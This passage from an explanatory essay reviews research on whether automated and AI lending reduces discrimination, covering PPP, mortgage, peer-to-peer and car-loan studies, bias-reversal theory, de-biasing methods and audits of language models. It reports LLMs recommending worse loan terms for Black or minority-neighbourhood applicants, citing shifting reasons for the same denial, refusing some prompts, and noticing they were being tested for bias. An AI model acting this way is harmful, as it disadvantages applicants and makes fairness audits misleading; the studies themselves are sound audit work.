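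| Where Lendio sent the application | Chance of a loan from that lender | Chance of getting no PPP loan anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Fintech lenders only | 0.0 | +0.6 |
| Conventional lenders only | −3.9 | +5.8 |
| Small banks only | −5.6 | +6.8 |

Fintech lenders made loans to a smaller share of the firms Lendio sent them than conventional lenders did (24% against 32%), but they treated Black-owned firms like any others, whereas conventional lenders did not. The last column matters most to applicants, because many firms that a conventional lender failed to serve never got a loan elsewhere.

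Howell and colleagues also tested whether banks had served their existing customers first. They matched about 168,000 borrowers to bank statements supplied by Ocrolus, a company that digitises financial documents for lenders and employs one of the authors. Banks did favour their own customers, but Black-owned firms in this sample were 5.5 percentage points more likely to borrow from a fintech lender, and the figure stayed the same when the researchers compared firms with accounts at the same bank. Differences in revenue, cash flow and rates of fraud did not explain the gap either.

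The effect may be larger or smaller in ordinary lending. During the pandemic rush for loans, a bank that ignored a Black-owned firm could replace it with an equally profitable White-owned one, so prejudice cost the bank almost nothing. In normal times, turning away good customers is expensive, which should discourage discrimination. But banks had largely stopped meeting applicants in person during the pandemic, and face-to-face lending may leave more room for bias.

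A larger difference is that software in the PPP did not have to judge creditworthiness. Checking a payroll record does not require a model trained on loan officers' past decisions, so the software was unlikely to inherit their bias. The programme shows that removing discretion can quickly help a group that staff had neglected, but it did not test what happens when a lender replaces the officer's judgment with a prediction based on the officer's records.

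### Mortgage prices and rejections

Mortgage lenders also set interest rates, and pricing software can discriminate against minorities even when no prejudice is involved. *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) compared the rates that Black, Latino and other borrowers paid on US mortgages. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac protect lenders against default on many of these loans in return for a fee, which depends on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the property's value (NBER, *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending*, 2019). The lender pays the same for credit risk on two borrowers who match on both, so any remaining difference in their rates comes from how the lender chose to price the loans.

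The researchers found that minority borrowers paid more than others with the same risk, especially in neighbourhoods with many minority residents. But their comparison of fintech and other lenders changed between versions of the study.

| Version | Extra interest paid by minority borrowers | Fintech lenders compared with others |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 draft | 0.08 percentage points on purchase loans | The same |
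| 2019 draft | 0.079 points on purchase loans, 0.036 on refinancing; $765 million a year in total | About 40% less discrimination; 0.053 points on purchase loans |
| Published in 2022 | More than $450 million a year in total | Similar for loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac; smaller gaps for some government-insured loans |

The 2018 figure comes from an early draft by Bartlett and colleagues, and the 2019 figures from the NBER summary. People who cite the study as proof that algorithms discriminate 40% less are relying on the draft. In the published version, fintech lenders had smaller gaps only on two groups of loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration: those issued from 2009 to 2015, and refinancing loans from 2018 and 2019.

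A profit motive could explain why automation did not eliminate the price gap. Lenders can charge more in places with little competition, or to customers who are unlikely to compare offers. If Rosa accepts the first quote she receives, a pricing model trained to maximise profit may learn to quote people like her a higher rate. Making that model more accurate would only help the lender find such customers. Bartlett and colleagues count this as discrimination under the disparate-impact standard because the higher price does not reflect credit risk.

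The 2019 draft also reported that lenders who dealt with applicants in person rejected minorities about 6% more often than comparable non-minority applicants, while algorithmic lenders showed no difference. The researchers calculated that discrimination by loan officers had denied loans to between 0.74 million and 1.3 million minority applicants from 2009 to 2015. They argued that these rejections must have reflected human bias, because a guarantee protected the lenders from default and they gave up profit by rejecting acceptable applicants.

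This argument depends on whether the applicants were comparable. The estimates of denial gaps did not adjust for applicants' credit scores, so they may count some justified rejections as discrimination. Fintech lenders could also show a smaller gap because their minority applicants had better credit, even if their software treated applicants no differently than other lenders did.

Later data suggest that the omission matters. In the study by Bhutta and colleagues, recorded risk factors such as credit scores explained most of the racial gaps in denials. Comparing traditional and fintech mortgage lenders is also a weak test of automation, because traditional lenders already run most applications through automated underwriting and fintech lenders still employ people to verify documents. In the PPP, by contrast, staff at some banks did nearly everything.

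### Whether models predict repayment better

To test whether a model predicts repayment better than a person, researchers need the model and the person to judge the same kind of loan, and then need to see which borrowers repay. One of the earliest comparisons involved Loan Prospector, the automated underwriting system that Freddie Mac introduced in 1995. *Automated Underwriting* (Gates, Waldron and Zorn, 2003) reproduces results that Gates and Zorn had obtained with their colleague Perry.

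The sample contained about 1,000 mortgages from 1993 and 1994 that Freddie Mac had bought under an affordable housing initiative. Loan officers had marked each one "accept" or "caution". The researchers ran the same loans through two versions of Loan Prospector and checked which borrowers had fallen 90 days behind by mid-2001. The table shows default rates relative to the average for the whole sample, which is set to 1.

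| Rating | Share of loans, 1995 version | Relative default rate | Share of loans, 2000 version | Relative default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 24.0% | 0.21 | 44.7% | 0.66 |
| Software accepts, officer cautions | 20.8% | 0.21 | 42.7% | 0.75 |
| Both caution | 27.7% | 1.52 | 5.8% | 2.55 |
| Software cautions, officer accepts | 27.5% | 1.75 | 6.9% | 3.52 |

When the software and the officers disagreed, the software was usually right. Loans that only the 1995 version accepted defaulted at a fifth of the average rate, while loans that only the officers accepted defaulted at 1.75 times the average. Combining the rows shows how little the officers' ratings revealed about risk:

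Loans officers accepted: (24.0 × 0.21 + 27.5 × 1.75) / 51.5 = 1.03

Loans officers marked "caution": (20.8 × 0.21 + 27.7 × 1.52) / 48.5 = 0.96

The loans that officers had accepted defaulted slightly more often than the ones they had doubts about. Gates and colleagues also report that the software was more accurate than officers for both minority and other families. The researchers worked for Freddie Mac, which had an interest in the result. Their sample was small and came from a special programme. It included only loans that a lender had made, so it provides no evidence about applicants whom officers had turned away.

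Johnson and Tzur-Ilan (2024), in *Automated Underwriting and Housing Market Dynamics*, study the same period and conclude that automated underwriting systems did much more than speed up processing, because they applied more complex lending rules based on statistics.

### A model can be more accurate and still biased

Fu, Huang and Singh (2020), in *Crowds, Lending, Machine, and Bias*, compared a model with a crowd of investors on Prosper, an American website where individuals lend to one another. Between March 2007 and October 2008, borrowers posted 247,443 loan requests, and investors funded about 8% of them by bidding against each other on the interest rate. The researchers could match 19,529 funded loans to their outcomes, and about 32% of these had defaulted.

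The researchers trained a model on these records to predict default. Selective labels made it difficult to compare the model with the crowd, so they had both choose only from the funded loans, and treated a higher interest rate as a sign that the crowd thought a loan was riskier. Letting only the model reject funded loans would have given it an unfair advantage. At every amount invested, the loans the model ranked as safest earned more than those the crowd ranked as safest.

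Investors may also have been willing to take more risk in return for higher interest. To allow for this, the researchers divided the crowd's loans into five portfolios with different levels of risk. They then removed the loans the model rated riskiest from the riskiest portfolio until its risk matched that of one of the others. The trimmed portfolio earned a higher return than the crowd's portfolio at the same level of risk.

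The model's advantage was greatest among risky borrowers, and Fu and colleagues attribute this to the auction's design. If one investor overestimated a borrower's risk and asked for too much interest, another could offer a lower rate, but nobody could raise a rate that was too low because an investor had underestimated the risk. The model was also more likely than the crowd to fund people who had low credit scores, had short credit histories or did not own a home.

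Accuracy and fairness do not necessarily improve together. The researchers found suggestive evidence that the model was biased by gender and race, although they had not given it either trait. Other inputs, such as a borrower's occupation or location, can stand in for these traits. The crowd was also biased on every measure of fairness the researchers tried. When they modified the model to remove its bias, it lost a little accuracy but still chose better loans than the crowd.

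The biased model matters for the self-correction claim because Fu and colleagues trained it on recorded defaults, not to imitate investors' decisions. Its predictions still differed between groups. Some of these differences could reflect real differences in risk, depending on the measure of fairness, but learning from repayment did not eliminate them.

### Why people make worse predictions

Loan officers may perform worse than models because they cannot use all the information in front of them. Liu (2020), in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, studied a large Chinese lender that assigned small-business borrowers to officers at random. Liu trained one model to predict repayment and a separate model to imitate each officer. The repayment model used 147 facts about borrowers, while individual officers used 25 to 56. Using the repayment model to give larger loans to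 the borrowers most likely to repay would have raised the lender's profit by at least 38%.

Officers also overreacted to alarming figures in a borrower's accounts. These figures did indicate higher risk, appearing for 28.1% of borrowers who defaulted and 15.8% of those who repaid, but officers reduced loans by more than that risk justified. A similar mistake could produce belief-based bias if an officer who correctly believes that immigrants default slightly more often exaggerates the difference and refuses Rosa because of it. Liu's result covers only accounting figures, so it does not show that officers treated any social group this way.

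Unlike the model, the officers could phone borrowers and ask questions, and what they learned helped predict repayment. If Rosa had a month without earnings, an officer could find out that she was recovering from an operation, but a model with only her bank records could not. Removing discretion therefore hurts applicants whom an officer would have used it to help. Howell and colleagues raise a similar concern about minority-owned firms that need help with their paperwork.

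The strongest recent comparison is *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025), which analysed a randomised experiment in car lending. Applications were assigned at random to loan officers or to automated underwriting (140,000 in total, according to an earlier version of the study). Both received similar applicants, so any difference in results must come from how they handled the applications.

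Loans underwritten by the software earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. Officers did about as well on simple, low-risk loans, but much worse as loans became riskier or more complex. They also fell further behind near thresholds where their own interests might conflict with the lender's. Indarte (2021) describes these in a discussion of *Rise of the Machines* as cases where someone had the most to gain from strategic manipulation. The software's advantage therefore seems to come partly from handling information better and partly from having no personal stake in the outcome.

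Jansen and colleagues found that the software's loans were more profitable but also carried higher interest rates, so borrowers did not necessarily get a better deal. The main results compare loans by risk and complexity, not by the borrower's race or sex. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that automated underwriting can outperform loan officers, but it does not show whether minority applicants gained or lost. Despite such findings, some lenders still leave most decisions to people, as the economist Sarah Khoei points out.

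### Whether bias falls when a lender updates its model

All these studies compare software with people, or automated lenders with less automated ones. To test self-correction, researchers would have to compare a model with later versions of itself. Gates and colleagues came closest when they ran applications from 2002 through the 1995, 2000 and 2002 versions of Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector. Because the applicants were the same each time, any change in the results came from the software.

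The acceptance rate for low- and moderate-income households rose from 51.8% under the 1995 version of Freddie Mac's system to 83.4% under the 2002 version. The difference in acceptance rates between these households and better-off ones shrank from roughly 20 percentage points to 7. In earlier work with Perry, Freddie Mac's researchers had found that acceptance rates rose each time the system's predictions improved, particularly for minority families. They saw this as evidence that better prediction expands access to loans.

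An approval gap can also narrow simply because a lender accepts more applicants from every group. If it approves everyone, there is no gap, however poor its model. In the sample of about 1,000 older mortgages, the 1995 version of Loan Prospector accepted 45% of loans and the 2000 version accepted 87%. The relative default rate among accepted loans rose from 0.21 to about 0.70, so Freddie Mac was accepting many borrowers who were riskier than those the first version had accepted. Better prediction may explain some of the change, but these figures cannot show how much came from that and how much from a more lenient cut-off.

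None of the studies of the PPP, mortgages, Prosper and car loans tested whether a model's bias falls as the lender retrains it. To test this, researchers would hold the overall approval rate constant and check whether each new version approved a larger share of the minority applicants who would repay. If the gap in true positive rates between minority and other applicants narrowed as the lender added repayment records, and nothing else about the model changed, that would be evidence that the new records reduced the bias. Researchers would also need to know whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

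## What a model copies from past loan decisions

The bias a model learns from past loan records depends largely on its label, the outcome it is trained to predict. A model trained to predict approval copies loan officers' prejudice directly, but if it is trained to predict repayment, their prejudice affects it only through their choice of borrowers. Whether new repayment records can reduce the bias depends on which kind the model has learned.

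### Imitating officers and predicting repayment

An invented example shows how far apart the two models can end up. Groups A and B each contain 100 applicants, and all 200 have identical files. An officer interviews everyone. In each group, 60 applicants interview well and 90% of them would repay, while 40 interview badly and 60% of them would repay. The true repayment rate is therefore the same in both groups:

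(60 × 90% + 40 × 60%) / 100 = 78%

The officer approves everyone in group A, but only the 60 applicants in group B who interview well. Nobody records the interviews, so a model can use only the applicant's file and group. Its predictions depend on which outcome it is trained to predict.

| Label | Records used for training | Prediction for group A | Prediction for group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | All 200 applicants | 100% | 60% |
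| Repaid | The 160 borrowers | 78% | 90% |
| Approved and repaid | All 200 applicants, with each rejection counted as a failure to repay | 78% | 54% |

The approval model reproduces the officer's prejudice exactly. The repayment model favours group B because the officer held that group to a higher standard and approved only its safest applicants. In the last row, the lender fills in the missing outcomes by assuming that rejected applicants would have defaulted, so the officer's prejudice again counts against group B.

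The repayment model still overestimates group B's repayment rate by 12 percentage points. A lender with a cut-off of 80% would therefore approve all of group B and none of group A, although the two groups are equally likely to repay. Collecting more records from the same officer would not correct this, since a larger sample would only make the 90% estimate more precise.

If the lender approved everyone in group B without the interviews, 78% of the new borrowers would repay, and retraining the model on their records would lower its prediction to that rate. This correction works because overestimating repayment leads to loans, whereas underestimating it leads to rejections, which produce no repayment records.

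### Rambachan and Roth's theorem

The example is one case of a general result that Rambachan and Roth (2019) call "bias reversal". In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, they proved that, under certain assumptions, the more prejudiced a decision-maker is against a group, the more a model trained on the resulting outcomes favours that group. They focus on police searches and extend the result to hiring and lending, where prejudice leads to fewer records about the group instead of more.

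In the lending version, each applicant has recorded features X, belongs to a group R (1 for the group the officer dislikes, 0 for the other), and makes an impression U that the officer observes but does not record. The officer uses all three to estimate the chance of repayment, and approves the applicant if

estimated chance of repayment ≥ c + τR

Here c is the ordinary standard and τ is the extra amount required of the disliked group. In the example, c is 55% and τ is 20 points, so the standard is 55% for group A and 75% for group B, which produces exactly the decisions described.

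The proof splits the officer's estimate into the average repayment rate for people with the same file and group (78% in the example) and an adjustment for the officer's impression (+12 points for a good interview, −18 for a bad one). The officer approves applicants from group B only if their adjustment is at least 75 − 78 = −3 points, so only those with good interviews pass. The model's prediction for the group is the average rate plus the average adjustment among those who passed, or 78 + 12 = 90%. Raising τ raises the lowest adjustment the officer accepts, so the average adjustment among borrowers rises or stays the same. The prediction for group A doesn't change, because τ does not apply to it.

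Becker's outcome test relies on the same logic. Becker took the disliked group's good repayment record as evidence of prejudice, but a model uses that record to predict that the whole group is safe.

The theorem gives the opposite result for the other two labels. As τ rises, fewer members of the disliked group get loans, so the share who are approved and the share who are approved and repay both fall or stay the same. A model trained on either label inherits the prejudice.

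Rambachan and Roth note that as prejudice grows, the repayment model's predictions for the disliked group become more favourable but less accurate. They do not claim that this reversed bias is fair. The result also applies to favouritism. If officers accept weaker applicants from a group they want to help, its borrowers will repay less often, and the model will overestimate the risk of lending to that group.

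The theorem still holds if officers make mistakes, as long as the errors are random and unrelated to the officer's impression of the applicant or the applicant's chance of repaying. Rambachan and Roth also checked it in a simulation based on more than 350,000 searches by New York police from 2008 to 2013. They deleted some searches to imitate different levels of prejudice against Black pedestrians, and treated the officer's stated reason for the stop as the unrecorded impression. As the simulated prejudice increased, a model trained on whether searches had found contraband placed fewer Black pedestrians in the riskier half, while models trained on the other two labels placed more there. Because the researchers created the prejudice themselves, the simulation confirms the logic but doesn't show that the same pattern occurs in real loan records.

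### When the reversal disappears or fails

The reversal happens only if officers know something that the file omits. If the officer in the example wrote down how each interview went, the model would predict 90% repayment after a good interview and 60% after a bad one, and group B would gain no undeserved advantage. The data would still lack loans to members of group B who interviewed badly, because the officer made none, so the model would have to assume that they repay at the same rate as similar members of group A.

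The theorem also takes the recorded features as given, but some of them may reflect earlier prejudice. Suppose Rosa's file shows that another lender refused her. If lenders refuse only risky native-born applicants but refuse some immigrants out of dislike, a past refusal indicates less risk for an immigrant than for a native-born applicant. A model that gives every refusal the same weight will overestimate Rosa's risk, even if its repayment labels are perfect.

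Nor does prejudice always leave an officer's judgment intact. In Rambachan and Roth's model, a prejudiced officer sets a higher standard but still picks the safest members of the disliked group. A real officer may pay less attention to them. If the officer in the example had approved 60 members of group B at random, 78% would have repaid and there would be no reversal. If the officer had misread the group so badly as to approve all 40 who interviewed badly and only 20 who interviewed well, the rate would have been

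(40 × 60% + 20 × 90%) / 60 = 70%

The repayment model would then underrate group B by 8 points and inherit the bias. Rambachan and Roth acknowledge that their conclusions might change if decisions reflect stereotypes or judgments that are noisier for one group than another.

Finally, the theorem describes what a model would predict with unlimited data. If the officer approved only five members of group B, each with a 90% chance of repaying, the chance that two or more defaulted would be about 8%. The model would then learn from a recorded repayment rate of 60% or less for a group whose true rate is 78%. If the officer approved nobody from group B, the theorem would not apply.

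### Why deleting the protected trait does not remove a copied bias

To comply with the law, a lender would normally delete traits such as race and national origin before training. In the example, deleting the group label completely removes the difference between the groups' predictions, because all 200 files are otherwise identical. The approval model then predicts 80% for everyone, and the repayment model predicts 82.5%.

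Real loan files contain clues to an applicant's group, such as a postcode. Suppose that 90% of group A and 10% of group B live in the north of a city, and everyone else lives in the south. The officer's decisions are the same as before, and the approval model is given each applicant's postcode but not their group.

| Postcode | Applicants from A | Applicants from B | Approved | Predicted approval rate |
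|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 90 | 10 | 90 + 6 = 96 | 96% |
| South | 10 | 90 | 10 + 54 = 64 | 64% |

The average prediction is now 92.8% for group A and 67.2% for group B. Although postcode is an imperfect clue to group, using it preserves about 26 points of the original 40-point gap. The officer never considered postcodes, but the model gives them weight because they help predict the officer's decisions.

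A repayment model can pick up the reversed bias in the same way, and would predict 79% for the north and 88% for the south. But Rambachan and Roth show that when clues are incomplete, the benefit can go to the wrong people. If most of the group B members whom the officer rejects have files typical of group A, their absence from the data raises the predictions for such files, which mainly helps group A.

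### Correcting a model of biased mortgage decisions

Tenev (2024), in *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions*, tested whether real mortgage files contain enough clues for this to happen by adding a known bias to them. In 2,067,993 applications from 2018 for standard 30-year home-purchase loans, he randomly changed approvals of Hispanic applicants to denials until their denial rate doubled. He then trained XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many small decision trees, to predict the altered decisions. Its inputs included credit score, debt, income, the property's value and type, and the county, but not ethnicity.

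Tenev compared this model with three attempts at correction. The first, FairXGBoost, penalises the model during training if its predictions are associated with ethnicity. The other two train the model with ethnicity included, then calculate two predictions for each applicant, one as if the applicant were Hispanic and one as if not. One method uses the average of the two predictions, weighted by each group's share of the population, and the other uses whichever is more favourable. In the invented example, averaging the approval model's predictions would give everyone 80%, and using the more favourable one would give everyone 100%.

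The table shows the denial rates when each model denies about 7.2% of all applicants, the overall denial rate in the altered data. Accuracy is the chance that the model ranks an application the lender actually denied as riskier than one the lender actually approved, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Decisions or model | Hispanic denial rate | Other applicants' denial rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
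| Original decisions | 9.5% | 6.2% | – |
| Decisions with added bias | 19.3% | 6.2% | – |
| Ethnicity deleted | 17.3% | 6.4% | 0.784 |
| Penalty during training | 10.9% | 6.9% | 0.704 |
| Average prediction | 13.5% | 6.7% | 0.785 |
| More favourable prediction | 13.6% | 6.7% | 0.785 |

Tenev had added nearly 10 points to the denial rate for Hispanic applicants, and deleting ethnicity still left the rate almost 8 points above the original. The model had two million applications to learn from, so a shortage of data did not cause the remaining bias. Its accuracy was almost the same as that of the two best corrections, so a lender that checked only accuracy would not have noticed the copied bias.

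The penalty produced the smallest gap between the groups, but partly by making worse predictions. It correctly predicted the fewest of the lenders' actual denials, and wrongly predicted denial for the most non-Hispanic applicants whom lenders had approved. Averaging and taking the more favourable prediction removed more than half of the added bias without reducing accuracy.

Which of those two methods worked better depended on how the bias had arisen. In a second experiment, Tenev changed approvals to denials in the neighbourhoods with the largest Hispanic populations, regardless of the applicant's ethnicity. The model again copied the bias, although its data included only the applicant's county, not the neighbourhood. This time, taking the more favourable prediction left two-thirds of the added denials of Hispanic applicants in place, because changing an applicant's ethnicity in the calculation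 did not change where the applicant lived. Averaging over counties as well as ethnicity worked much better, but it discarded any legitimate information about risk that the county provided.

Tenev knew what bias the data contained because he had put it there. A real lender does not know which past denials were unfair, or whether officers reacted to ethnicity or to neighbourhood. The corrections also require data on applicants' ethnicity, and Tenev takes no position on whether using that data would be legal. The corrections make a model of approvals imitate the officers less closely, but they add no evidence about who repays.

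### Language models that judge loans

A lender can give Rosa's application to a large language model (LLM) and ask for a decision without supplying any records of past loans. The LLM's developer trains it to predict the next word in large amounts of text, then adjusts it to follow instructions. That text may contain associations between race and money that influence the answer, so the decision may be biased even though the model didn't learn from the officers' verdicts.

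The self-correction claim does not apply to such a model. If Rosa gets the loan and repays it, the LLM does not change. The developer may later release a new version, but ordinarily will not have trained it on the lender's repayment records.

The best-known early test, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024), used models that developers have since replaced. The researchers took 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, combining two races (Black and White) with three credit scores (640, 715 and 790). They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. It recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for White applicants with otherwise identical applications, and recommended interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. Among applicants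 with low credit scores, the approval gap was 13.3 points.

These prompts stated the applicant's race, which a lender would be unlikely to do. When the prompts instead used names associated with Black or White Americans, the approval gap fell to 1.3 points and the difference in interest rates fell to 0.10 points. When only the applicant's city varied, the difference in interest rates was 0.06 points and the approval gap was not statistically significant.

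Newer or larger models were not reliably fairer. All eight models tested, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, recommended higher interest rates for applicants described as Black. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had a larger approval gap (9.8 points) than the smaller Sonnet, and it answered only 74% of the prompts that described the applicant as Black.

In slides from January 2026, Bowen and colleagues reported results for 1,000 approved mortgages with known outcomes. When the prompt disclosed race, GPT-4 Turbo recommended interest rates 0.43 percentage points higher for Black borrowers with the same credit score, debt and down payment. Repayment records did not appear to justify the higher rates. Black borrowers' delinquency rate was about 1 point higher than that of other borrowers before adjusting for risk, and slightly lower afterwards. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the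 margin of error was about 8 points, so the sample was too small to rule out a real difference in risk.

#### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Some later tests again found large gaps. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, made two versions of each of 8,373 denied mortgage applications. One gave the real neighbourhood, where many residents belonged to a minority, and the other gave a mostly White neighbourhood with a similar average income in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's finances were identical in both. The prompt stated the percentage of minority residents but not the applicant's race.

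Three of the four models denied the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often. Averaged across states and groups, the gap was 12.0 percentage points for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, 8.8 for a version of it specialised in finance, 4.1 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.6 for Mistral-7B. The largest gap was in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of applications when the neighbourhood was Hispanic and 34.0% of the same applications when it was White.

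The models' reasons for denying the same person also changed with the neighbourhood. Llama-3.1-8B cited inadequate collateral in 39.7% of denials in New York's Hispanic neighbourhoods and 25.4% of the matching denials in White ones, although the loan was the same share of the property's value. The finance model cited credit history more often in several minority areas, even though the prompt contained no credit history. Most of the extra reasons were not ones the real lender had given, so the models were not simply repeating the loan officers' reasoning about these applicants.

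Several features of the test may have enlarged the gaps. Without a credit score, the models had less information and may have relied more on the neighbourhood. All the applications had failed in real life, and Bowen and colleagues had found the largest disparities among weak applications. All four models were also small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and a lender would be more likely to use a larger one.

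Larger models did better in a test that used names. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In each field, they combined 12 fictional files with 40 pairs of names and asked the models to rate applicants, decide on them or rank them. None of the 36 planned comparisons between White and other names showed a statistically significant difference after correcting for the number of tests.

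For lending, this is good evidence against a sizeable bias in ratings but weaker evidence about rankings, because the ranking test could have missed a penalty twice as large as the one reported in an earlier study of charitable aid. When four applications differed only in the name, every model ranked them as equal, but 89% of the time the models described the request as a test of fairness or bias. The researchers therefore based their ranking results on applications of varying quality, which the models described that way, unprompted, only 2% of the time.

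The results of the two tests are compatible. A name is a much weaker signal than a stated percentage of minority residents, and even GPT-4 Turbo showed only a small approval gap when Bowen and colleagues used names. Agarwal and colleagues did not test large models, and Vohra and Ravikiran did not vary the neighbourhood, so it is unclear how the strongest models would respond to neighbourhood information.

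Random variation can also look like bias, because an LLM may score the same application differently on two occasions. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) shows that if six groups receive random scores, the gap between the highest and lowest averages about 2.25 times the gap between two random scores. In an earlier draft, the researchers mistook a ratio of about 2.4 for substantial bias. After correcting the method, they examined 7,909 decisions by four models and found a consistent difference between groups only in hiring, where it was small and White men's names scored lowest.

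The same caution applies to *MASCA* (2025), which tested a system of several cooperating LLMs on 115 credit applications. Changing the applicant from male to female altered 14 outcomes, but some outcomes might also have changed if the researchers had rerun the same applications unaltered.

An LLM can also affect a loan without deciding on it. Mortgage lenders are already deploying AI agents to check documents, according to Columbia DAPLab's *MortarBench* (2026), a set of tests for such agents. One test added payments from named individuals to an applicant's bank statement and asked the agent to find transactions of foreign origin. Models from Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Moonshot's Kimi labelled the payment as foreign in all 120 cases where the sender had an Arabic, Hindi or Mandarin Chinese name. On average, the models were 58.3 percentage points more likely to apply the label to non-English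 names than to English ones. *MortarBench*'s purpose-built agent reduced the gap to 33.1 points. If Rosa's brother sends her money from across town, a false label could mean extra paperwork for her before anyone has assessed her risk.

#### Whether instructions remove the bias

Since an LLM does not learn from a lender's loans, the simplest remedy is to change its instructions. In the 2024 experiment, telling GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias" eliminated the approval gap and reduced the interest rate gap by about 60%. Telling it to comply with fair-lending law reduced the approval gap by only about 70% and the interest rate gap by about 30%.

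Agarwal and colleagues found instructions much less dependable. Telling the models to ignore the neighbourhood reduced Llama-3.1-8B's average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but slightly increased Qwen2.5-7B's. Asking Llama-3.1-8B to act as a fair-lending examiner raised its gap to 14.1 points. Anti-bias instructions also led the models to give "other" as a reason for denial more often in minority neighbourhoods, which leaves applicants with nothing specific to fix or dispute. The researchers did not use each model's intended prompt format, which may have weakened the instructions.

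The self-correction claim could apply to an LLM if a lender trained it further on whether the lender's own borrowers repaid their loans. The LLM would then be a repayment model, but its new training data would again leave out everyone the loan officers had turned away.

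## Which human biases repayment data can correct: evidence from a microlender

Repayment records can correct an officer's mistaken beliefs about immigrants, but not a dislike of them. If an officer rejects Rosa because he believes immigrants default more often, evidence that she repays her loans would count against that belief. An officer who rejects her out of dislike may already expect her to repay, so the same evidence would give him no reason to change his decision.

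What the officer can learn also depends on whose repayments they see. They can learn about Rosa from her own record and about immigrants as a group from the records of thousands of them.

| Officer's bias | If Rosa repays a loan | If the lender studies many loans to immigrants |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken belief that immigrants default more | The officer relies on the belief less when judging Rosa | The records contradict the belief |
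| Accurate belief that immigrants default more | The officer relies on the belief less when judging Rosa | The records confirm the belief |
| Dislike of immigrants | No change | No change |

The self-correction claim is about what a model learns when a lender retrains it on the records of many borrowers. The most detailed evidence from a real lender covers only what loan officers learn from individual borrowers who return for another loan.

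### How a belief fades while a dislike remains

Bohren, Imas and Rosenberg (2019), in *The Dynamics of Discrimination*, worked out the difference mathematically for people who judge the work of others. Applied to a loan officer, their formula gives the amount by which the officer rates an immigrant below a native-born applicant with an identical file:

Gap = g × k / (k + e) + c

Here g is the difference the officer believes exists between the groups' average quality, and k measures how closely the officer expects individuals to match their group's average. e is the precision of the evidence about the individual, and c is the penalty the officer imposes out of dislike.

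Suppose g is 10 points, c is 5 points and k is 1. With no evidence about the individual, the gap is 15 points. It falls to 10 when e is 1, to 7 when e is 4 and to 6 when e is 9. Better evidence can never bring the gap below the 5 points that come from dislike. Philippon's model of a prejudiced algorithm has a term like the one containing g but nothing like c, so its optimistic result applies only to prejudiced beliefs.

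The formula also shows why nobody can identify an officer's motive from one set of decisions. An officer with no mistaken belief and a dislike worth 15 points would produce the same initial gap. The two officers' decisions start to differ only when they see better evidence about individuals.

Bohren and colleagues used this difference in an experiment on Mathematics Stack Exchange, a website where users post and answer mathematics questions and vote on each other's posts, raising or lowering a public reputation score. The researchers posted 280 original questions from accounts with male or female names. Half of the accounts were new. Research assistants had built up the other half until their reputations were in the top quarter of the site. The researchers then randomly reassigned the names on these established accounts, so men's and women's accounts had earned their reputations in the same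 way. They also answered other users' questions from a separate set of new accounts.

The table shows the average number of reputation points each post earned.

| Post | Female name | Male name |
|---|---|---|
| Question from a new account | 4.7 | 7.5 |
| Question from an established account | 7.0 | 3.9 |
| Answer from a new account | 4.6 | 3.2 |

The differences for questions were statistically significant, but the difference for answers was not. Voters can check whether an answer is correct, but whether a question is interesting or useful is more subjective. Dislike of women should have reduced their votes on both, so the researchers concluded that the bias against new female accounts came from beliefs.

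The reversal among established accounts suggests that at least some voters held mistaken beliefs. If all voters shared a belief and knew they shared it, evidence would shrink the gap but never reverse it. The researchers show that a reversal can happen if some voters underrate women and others know this. The better-informed voters are then more impressed by a woman's high reputation than by a man's, because she earned it despite harsher judgments.

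A borrower's history contains both judgments, such as earlier approvals, and outcomes, such as repaid loans. An officer who knows that colleagues are hard on immigrants could reasonably be more impressed by Rosa's approval than by a native-born applicant's. Repayment does not depend on a colleague's opinion, so in this theory it would narrow the gap caused by a belief but not reverse it.

### The microlender and its officers

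*Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias*, by Xiyang Hu, Yan Huang, Beibei Li and Tian Lu (written for a 2021 workshop and posted online in 2022), applied the same logic to a large Asian microlender. The lender's loans averaged about $450 and lasted one to eight months, at an annual interest rate of about 18%. Borrowers used them for needs such as medical bills, education and working capital for small businesses. The lender assigned each application to an officer at random, and officers made every decision without a model.

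The data cover 311,200 applications from 139,454 people between January 2015 and September 2017. Officers approved 44% of them. Just under a fifth of applicants were women, and officers approved women more often than men. More than 53,000 people applied at least twice, so the researchers could see how officers treated the same person before and after a loan.

They described the officers' decisions with equations and estimated the numbers that best reproduced the actual approvals. An officer begins with a belief about a new applicant's credit quality, Q, based on facts such as income, education, home ownership and sex. The officer converts this into a chance of repayment:

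p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Q))

The value the officer places on making the loan is then

u = z × [p × a − (1 − p) × b] − c + ε

The symbols have the following meanings:

- a is the lender's profit if the borrower repays, and b is its loss if the borrower defaults, so the part in square brackets is the expected profit.
- z measures how much weight officers give to a unit of profit. The estimate is 0.0154.
- c is a penalty that applies only to men, whatever their expected profit. The estimate is 0.2390, and this is the preference-based bias.
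- ε is a random element that stands for everything else that affects the decision.

The belief-based bias is in Q. Officers started men 0.1042 lower than women with the same other characteristics.

After a loan ends, the officer updates Q using the borrower's record:

New Q = (1 − α_D − α_A − α_H) × old Q + α_D × Q_D + α_A × Q_A + α_H × Q_H

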